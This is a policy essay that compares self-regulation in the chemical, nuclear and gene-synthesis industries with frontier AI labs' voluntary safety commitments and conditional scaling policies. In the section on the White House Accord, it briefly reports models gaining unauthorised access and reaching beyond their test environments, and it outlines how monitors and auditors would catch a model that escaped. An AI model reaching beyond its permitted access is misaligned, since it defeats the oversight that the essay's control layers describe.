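Industries police themselves best when outsiders inspect what each company does, and a company that fails the inspection loses something it needs. American nuclear operators have worked under both conditions since the 1980s. The chemical industry's main programme had neither in its first decade, and its members cut their pollution no faster than companies that never joined.

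### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices.

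The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

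King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a plant of a particular size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

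Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, and in the basic models the difference was statistically significant. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for all company characteristics that stayed the same over time, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped and some evidence that it slowed improvement.

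The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members did get cleaner. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data up to 2001 and reached a more negative conclusion. They estimated that toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at plants whose owners had joined than at comparable plants whose owners had not.

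The programme may have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company therefore has more reason to act on a colleague's advice about explosions than about pollution.

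### Why poor performers join

A scheme suffers from adverse selection when it attracts the members it least wants, as when people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Membership gave them some protection, because after an accident a company could cite the codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had.

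One weakness in the evidence is that many of these companies had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, so they had not joined to hide behind the programme. King and Lenox also found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join after 1990.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. He and Nash only speculate that the threat of expulsion explains the difference, and four programmes can differ in many other ways. But it makes sense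 that a company with something to hide would avoid a programme that might expel it.

By 2002 the chemical association had replaced its codes with what it called a "modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it also required every member to get certification from an outside auditor. Critics had wanted this reform, but it made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on average emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

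The audits probably achieved little because they checked procedures rather than pollution. The *Responsible Care Overview*, published by the trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, describes the auditors' job as confirming that a company has implemented the programme's requirements. A company can have every required procedure in place and pollute as much as before. An auditor who confirmed that a frontier lab had a safety framework, but never tested its models, might achieve just as little.

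### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO has 22 full members, and it says that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

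About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The inspectors watch operators at work, question them and look at the equipment. INPO also collects data between visits, on everything from individual components to the plant's power output. If it finds a large enough gap in performance, it writes an "area for improvement", as INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO deals directly with workers, managers and senior executives, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* gives this as one reason for INPO's success.

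INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face the people whose businesses it is endangering. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means the public has to take INPO's word for how well the system works.

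A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets them. Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American law gives the companies another reason to watch one another. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

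INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. INPO can also bypass executives and go to a company's directors. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 INPO sent the owner's directors a scathing report on the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

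*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history of INPO, explains why competitors would submit to this. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that after Three Mile Island the companies realised an accident at any plant would affect them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," he said. Later events supported his view, since the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012.

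Rees calls the industry's self-regulation a success, and the record on shutdowns supports that view. In 1980 the typical American reactor had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO was not the only reason, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Inspectors also miss some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

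INPO also had an easier start than a club of AI labs would. The electricity companies were mostly local monopolies with regulated prices, so one company lost nothing by teaching another to run its reactor safely. New competitors are now testing the arrangement. Several nuclear startups were reluctant to join in April 2026 (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). In July TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

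### The same idea across borders

The World Association of Nuclear Operators applies INPO's methods worldwide. According to INPO's *Our Partners*, every company and country with a working commercial nuclear plant takes part. The association has offices in Moscow, Shanghai and Atlanta, and INPO runs the association's American centre in Atlanta. So operators from rival states have let one another's engineers into their plants for decades.

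The association has much less power over its members than INPO does. No international regulator can close a plant on its advice, so it depends mainly on persuasion and the opinion of other operators. Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member in 2011, when a tsunami caused three of the plant's reactors to melt down. The association's reviewers had concentrated on how staff ran a plant, and did not assess whether its sea wall was high enough. After the disaster, members agreed to reviews every four years instead of every six, and extended them to cover emergency planning and some aspects of design.

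This is probably the best precedent for inspections that include both American and Chinese labs. But a visitor to a frontier lab might learn how to build a better model. An engineer visiting a foreign power station learns little that would help a company take the station's customers, because a Chinese station doesn't compete with one in Ohio.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order compete directly with one another. A customer sends them a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post, so a supplier could unknowingly help somebody build a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to prevent this. Members use software to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and they check who the customer is. If the software finds a match, a biologist examines the order, and the company can refuse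 it and alert the authorities.

The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Even if that is right, it gives much less than 80% of the protection that full coverage would, because someone who wants a pathogen needs only one careless supplier. The members' screening is also imperfect. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including members of the consortium, and 36 sent the DNA.

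Screening puts members at a disadvantage. Much of the cost is the time trained biologists spend reviewing the many harmless orders that the software flags. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of their time, so screening takes up a growing share of what a member can charge. A non-member can avoid this cost, deliver sooner and serve the customers whom members turn away. The head of Securitas feared a similar disadvantage from accepting union terms that his competitors did not accept.

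A large buyer can remove the disadvantage. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, so suppliers would have had to screen to win a good deal of business. The next administration ordered a rewrite of the policy in May 2025, which shows that a rule that depends on one government's purchasing can change when that government's policy does.

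### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has fewer companies than the chemical industry, which gives it one clear advantage. King and Lenox mention INPO's small membership as one reason it could succeed where Responsible Care had not. The chief executives of a dozen labs could all attend one meeting, and each would know whose model had failed.

Inspection is a bigger problem. King, summarising his research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. Some labs have started to admit outside evaluators, but nobody inspects all the leading American and Chinese labs to a common standard. The chemical industry's experience suggests that inspectors would need to test models and watch how staff respond to warnings, as INPO's teams watch reactor operators. Published scores of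 how well AI companies keep their promises could embarrass a poor performer much as INPO's grades do, but only if the scores measure conduct as well as paperwork.

An AI lab also has little to lose by failing an inspection. It can train a model without a licence, and no insurer can stop it. Insurance may be the easiest of INPO's supports to copy. If large customers or legislators required labs to insure against serious accidents, insurers would have a reason to demand inspections and charge careless labs more. But they would struggle to set a price because they have few past losses to base it on, and a catastrophe could bankrupt them along with the lab.

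No American agency can shut down a dangerous operation at a frontier lab the way the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models, so a private inspector would have a regulator to report to, at least for models on sale in Europe. Without the NRC, INPO might have had to rely on embarrassment alone, as Responsible Care did.

The inspecting body also needs some distance from the industry's lobbyists. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes how INPO's leaders explained their system to the presidential commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The oil industry then created its own safety centre, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. King and Lenox think sanctions need to come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association can protect its members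 by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem.

### Would an accident at one lab hurt the others?

The chemical industry shows how this can happen. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) measured how other chemical companies' share prices changed over the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the industry's own safety programme, the loss rose to about 1.1%. Once the programme began, the loss almost disappeared, mainly because investors stopped marking down the whole industry when a member of the programme had an accident.

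So Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation in the same years that it failed to reduce members' pollution. Barnett and King think that plant tours and quick, coordinated explanations after accidents may have reassured people. A club of AI labs could similarly reassure legislators, who might then put off laws that would have made the models safer.

An accident can also help a company's rivals. The economists Larry Lang and René Stulz found in 1992 that a bankruptcy usually lowered the share prices of other firms in the industry, but raised them where a few firms with little debt dominated the market. In October 2023, a robotaxi owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi business. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits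 and expanded.

An industry's interest in policing itself depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell its companies apart. California's regulators could see that the car was Cruise's and that the company had been slow to show them the full video. After Bhopal, few people living near a chemical plant could judge whether it was safer than Union Carbide's. Lenox argues that when the public has good information about each company, a careful company can earn a better reputation on its own and has less need of an industry programme. Publishing good safety data about each lab would therefore reward careful labs, but could also weaken their interest in correcting careless ones.

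The kind of accident also matters. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, customers can switch to another, and rivals gain. If somebody uses a model to carry out an attack that kills thousands, legislators are unlikely to restrict only the lab that made it. Between these extremes, a lab may expect to share the blame for a rival's accident but also to gain some of the rival's customers. It would then have reason to support common rules while doing little to help that rival improve.

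Companies have usually recognised a shared danger only after a disaster. INPO, Responsible Care, the World Association of Nuclear Operators and the Bangladesh Accord each followed one. The gene synthesis companies organised without a disaster, three years after a journalist at *The Guardian* showed how easy it was to order a fragment of smallpox DNA. They had seen that governments might regulate them, and they still controlled most of the market.

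## What have AI companies promised, and what have they done?

AI companies have made three main sets of joint safety promises: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None of them sets a penalty for breaking a promise. The companies have mostly done what also helps sell their products, such as describing what a model can do. They have been slower to publish plans that could require them to hold back a model. Eight of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul had published no such plan by late 2025, about ten months after the deadline.

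### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the first promises to the Biden administration in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each company made eight commitments:

- test models with "red teams", people inside and outside the company who try to make a model do something dangerous
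- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images
- publish each model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about the technology

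The companies said they would start immediately, but they set no deadlines. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody revoked the commitments, so they still formally apply.

It was never entirely clear which models the commitments covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign and have to do very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

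### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It divided the eight commitments into 30 items, using the commitments' own words, and looked for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each item its documents showed it had carried out, and zero otherwise.

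Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. The companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, for example, without saying how much of either would be enough.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

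OpenAI's result shows how the scoring worked:

| Commitment | Items met | What OpenAI's documents did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team testing | 3 of 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect threats from insiders |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Identifying AI-made content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Its model's limitations and appropriate uses |
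| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | A trust and safety team with enough resources or authority |
| Help with society's problems | 2 of 3 | Support for citizens' understanding of AI |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items, or 83.3%. Every item counts equally, so the missing insider programme lowered its score by as much as the missing help for citizens. King and Lenox, by contrast, weighted chemicals by toxicity when they measured pollution. For anyone worried mainly about the theft of a dangerous model, the separate rows are more useful than the total.

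The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that does not fit its own counts.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two items out of three, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Weak security would be a serious problem because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards.

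But a zero here may not mean a company had weak security. Companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they protect their models, and some signatories mostly did not develop their own models. The second-lowest average, 34.4% for rewarding people who report flaws, is more informative. A reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it, so the eight companies that scored zero probably offered little.

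High scores can mislead too. The average for identifying AI-made content was 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 83.9%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they also have a commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

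Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, and the companies had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments. Some companies may have kept promises in private, and others may have got points for policies they did not follow closely, since nobody visited to check. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

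The scores also do not show how much the promises changed what companies did. A lab that already tested its models before July 2023 would get the same points as one that started because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each promise. Such reports would have taken little work, and without them an average score of 53% could reflect a large effect or none.

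### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included most of the leading American labs, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Two American companies, Magic and Nvidia, and two Chinese ones, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

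Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also had to explain how the company would tell whether a model was approaching a threshold and how it would respond. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

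This last promise goes further than anything in the 2023 commitments, but Anthropic's removal of its own pause pledge in 2026 shows how easily a company can retreat from such a promise. Each company also chooses its own thresholds, so one that set them very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop. The commitments don't name anyone who could object.

The evaluation organisation METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Williams and Freund later also counted twelve. The eight signatories missing from METR's list were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

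Nine of the eleven American companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries had, and none of the three from China. The Seoul commitments were the most international of the three sets of promises, and publishing a framework was the easiest part of them to keep.

Some of the gaps matter little. Inflection, for example, largely stopped competing in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Zhipu and MiniMax matter more because they release capable models whose weights anyone can download. European law may also fill some of the gaps. IBM and Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework and give it to the regulator.

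### Publishing a framework and following it

A published framework may be weak. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry but, judging by the 52% figure, most companies could improve a good deal just by borrowing from their rivals.

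In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published grades for eight companies. A panel of outside experts judged the companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control much more capable systems.

Both assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they are better evidence of the quality of the promises than of whether companies keep them. Some decisions suggest that the frameworks affect what companies do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter security and new filters to block help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. Those filters also block some harmless requests, so the decision had a commercial cost. In October 2024, Anthropic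 admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, a breach outsiders would have struggled to discover.

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handled the model's weights. Anthropic disclosed the change. It could then say it met its standard, but it might not have met the one in force a few weeks earlier.

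### Missed deadlines and disputed breaches

xAI is the clearest case of a company missing its deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft framework, which applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. xAI published the revised version in August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied to critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report on the model in August.

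Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short account of the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental, and it told journalists that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

The parliamentarians' complaint about Google's openness was fair, but Google probably didn't clearly breach the Seoul text, which requires companies to be transparent but sets no deadline for reports on individual models. They might have had a stronger case under the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised reports on all significant new public releases, though Google could have argued that an experimental version didn't count.

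OpenAI used this kind of argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without the safety document that normally accompanies its models. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need the document. The 2023 wording partly supports OpenAI, since it covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. GPT-4.1 customers might still reasonably have expected the document.

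A later dispute concerned OpenAI's own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model could.

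OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a company should not be the only judge of what its promise means, and in this case OpenAI might not be. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for a frontier lab, but the law lets someone outside the company take a disputed promise to court, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2023 ones did.

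### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because the accord covers today's frontier models. The president had just made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

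The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
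3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access by its models, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If a model under test gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers, the monitoring in the first layer ought to catch it. If it doesn't, the internal team ought to find out why, and the outside auditor ought to notice if that team has missed the fault or played it down. The directors would then hear about the problem from people who did not cause it. Large companies check their accounts in much the same way.

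The arrangement could make a lab safer, especially if its managers were ignoring their own staff, but it does less to reassure the lab's rivals. Mascellino mentions no deadline, no penalty, and no duty to publish the auditor's findings or show them to the other signatories. Cooperation between rivals depends on the chance that a rival detects a breach, and an audit that goes only to a company's own directors doesn't change that chance. Nuclear operators share their inspection grades with every chief executive in the industry. The six companies could do something similar at the regular meetings they also agreed to hold to establish standards and best practices.

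All six companies that signed the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had signed the 2023 ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both, did not sign the accord, and neither did any company based outside the United States. Nvidia has leverage over most of the other signatories because it supplies many of the chips they train on, but Mascellino reports no promise to withhold chips from a company that breaks the accord.

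Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

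It will be hard to tell what the accord has changed, for the same reason as in 2023. Several signatories already had internal safety teams and used outside evaluators, so they could carry on as before and call it compliance. Without exposing any trade secrets, each company could start by naming its outside auditor and the directors on its committee, and by saying which of its checks are new.

The public knows even less about another voluntary arrangement, under which the federal government reviews frontier models in support of an executive order of 2 June 2026. The government had not released the arrangement's terms by early September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Trump. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access. There may be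 good reasons to keep test results secret, since they could help an attacker, but secrecy about what the companies have agreed to do is much harder to justify.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The companies already have a body in which they can develop common standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as putting safety frameworks into practice, and has helped fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and worrying new capabilities.

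These six companies had the six highest scores in the study of the 2023 commitments. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership directly explains only a little of the gap, because a company could get one point, worth 3.3 percentage points, for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. The forum's reports may also have helped its members keep their promises. It seems more likely that the members scored well because they were large developers of frontier models, for whom the White House had mainly written the commitments. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, so they had longer to publish evidence.

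The forum has little power to discipline a member. Its founders said at its announcement that members had to show a strong commitment to safety, so it could presumably exclude a company that plainly lacked one. But it has published no procedure for hearing complaints, imposing fines or expelling members. It does not grade its members as INPO grades nuclear plants, and any penalty would need the votes of companies that might later face one themselves.

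Expulsion from the forum might not hurt a lab much. A diamond dealer expelled from the New York club lost access to most of the trade, but an expelled lab could still train models, buy chips and sell to the same customers. It would mainly lose the other members' warnings about threats and dangerous capabilities, and those members would have good reason to keep sending them, because a careless lab needs them most.

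## Can a lab's promise depend on what its rivals do?

A lab can promise to be careful on condition that its rivals are careful too. This is easier than promising unconditionally, because the lab does not risk falling behind by being the only one to keep its word. But if every lab waits for the others, none of them has to do anything. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind with more modest plans of its own and a set of promises that depend on what its competitors do.

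### From a pledge to a condition

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, promised to pause training or delay a release whenever the company could not put in place the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, except in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A year later Anthropic added a wider exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its models would then add little to the risk.

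Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the exception the main principle. The company argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

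The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any lab whose models can automate AI research be able to protect them from hackers backed by leading states. It hopes to meet that standard itself but does not promise to. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and publish reports on the risks.

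Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment. In a narrow sense it did not, since it had always been free to amend the policy and it announced the change openly. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before facing that situation. The company can reply that it was more honest to withdraw the promise than to keep one it expected to break. Its argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. That may be true, but Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in believing it.

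### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
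| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

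A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and progress seems likely to speed up further. The doubling is measured against the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

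The company may be close to that threshold. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's comparison differs slightly from the one in the policy, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also found the threshold hard to define, and rewrote the definition in April and again in July. In July it specified that AI progress must speed up, so the threshold does not apply if AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

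Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead is weaker than it looks, because delay uses up the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could wait about three months before its rivals caught up and the promise no longer applied. According to ABC News, Amodei wrote in an essay that November that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

None of the three scenarios requires a delay in a close race where one capable competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, which leaves the decision to the company. But if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing out that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report on what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both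 approve the report.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved

Anthropic's main rivals had already allowed themselves similar flexibility. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

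Google DeepMind included a broader clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some measures to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It set no procedure for deciding whether they had.

OpenAI starts with a full set of safeguards and can drop some of them if a rival is careless, whereas Appendix A gives Anthropic extra duties if a rival behaves well. OpenAI's clause probably protects better against a gradual decline in safeguards, because OpenAI has to announce any change and remain more protective than the careless rival. But safeguards only slightly stricter than those of the least careful lab might still be very weak.

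### Three labs that wait for each other

Suppose three labs each promise to keep strong safeguards if the other two do. If all three have safeguards, each must keep them. If none has them, no lab's condition is met, so all three can carry on without safeguards and without breaking their promises.

Payoffs show why both situations tend to last. Suppose a lab with safeguards gets 3 if both rivals also have them and 0 otherwise, while a lab without safeguards gets 2 if both rivals have them and 1 otherwise. When all three have safeguards, a lab that drops them goes from 3 to 2. When none has them, a lab that adopts them alone goes from 1 to 0. No lab gains by moving first, although each would prefer that all three had safeguards.

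Whether a lab keeps its safeguards then depends on how likely it thinks both rivals are to have theirs. If that probability is p, a lab that keeps its safeguards can expect 3p, and a lab that drops them can expect 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping them is better only if p is more than one half.

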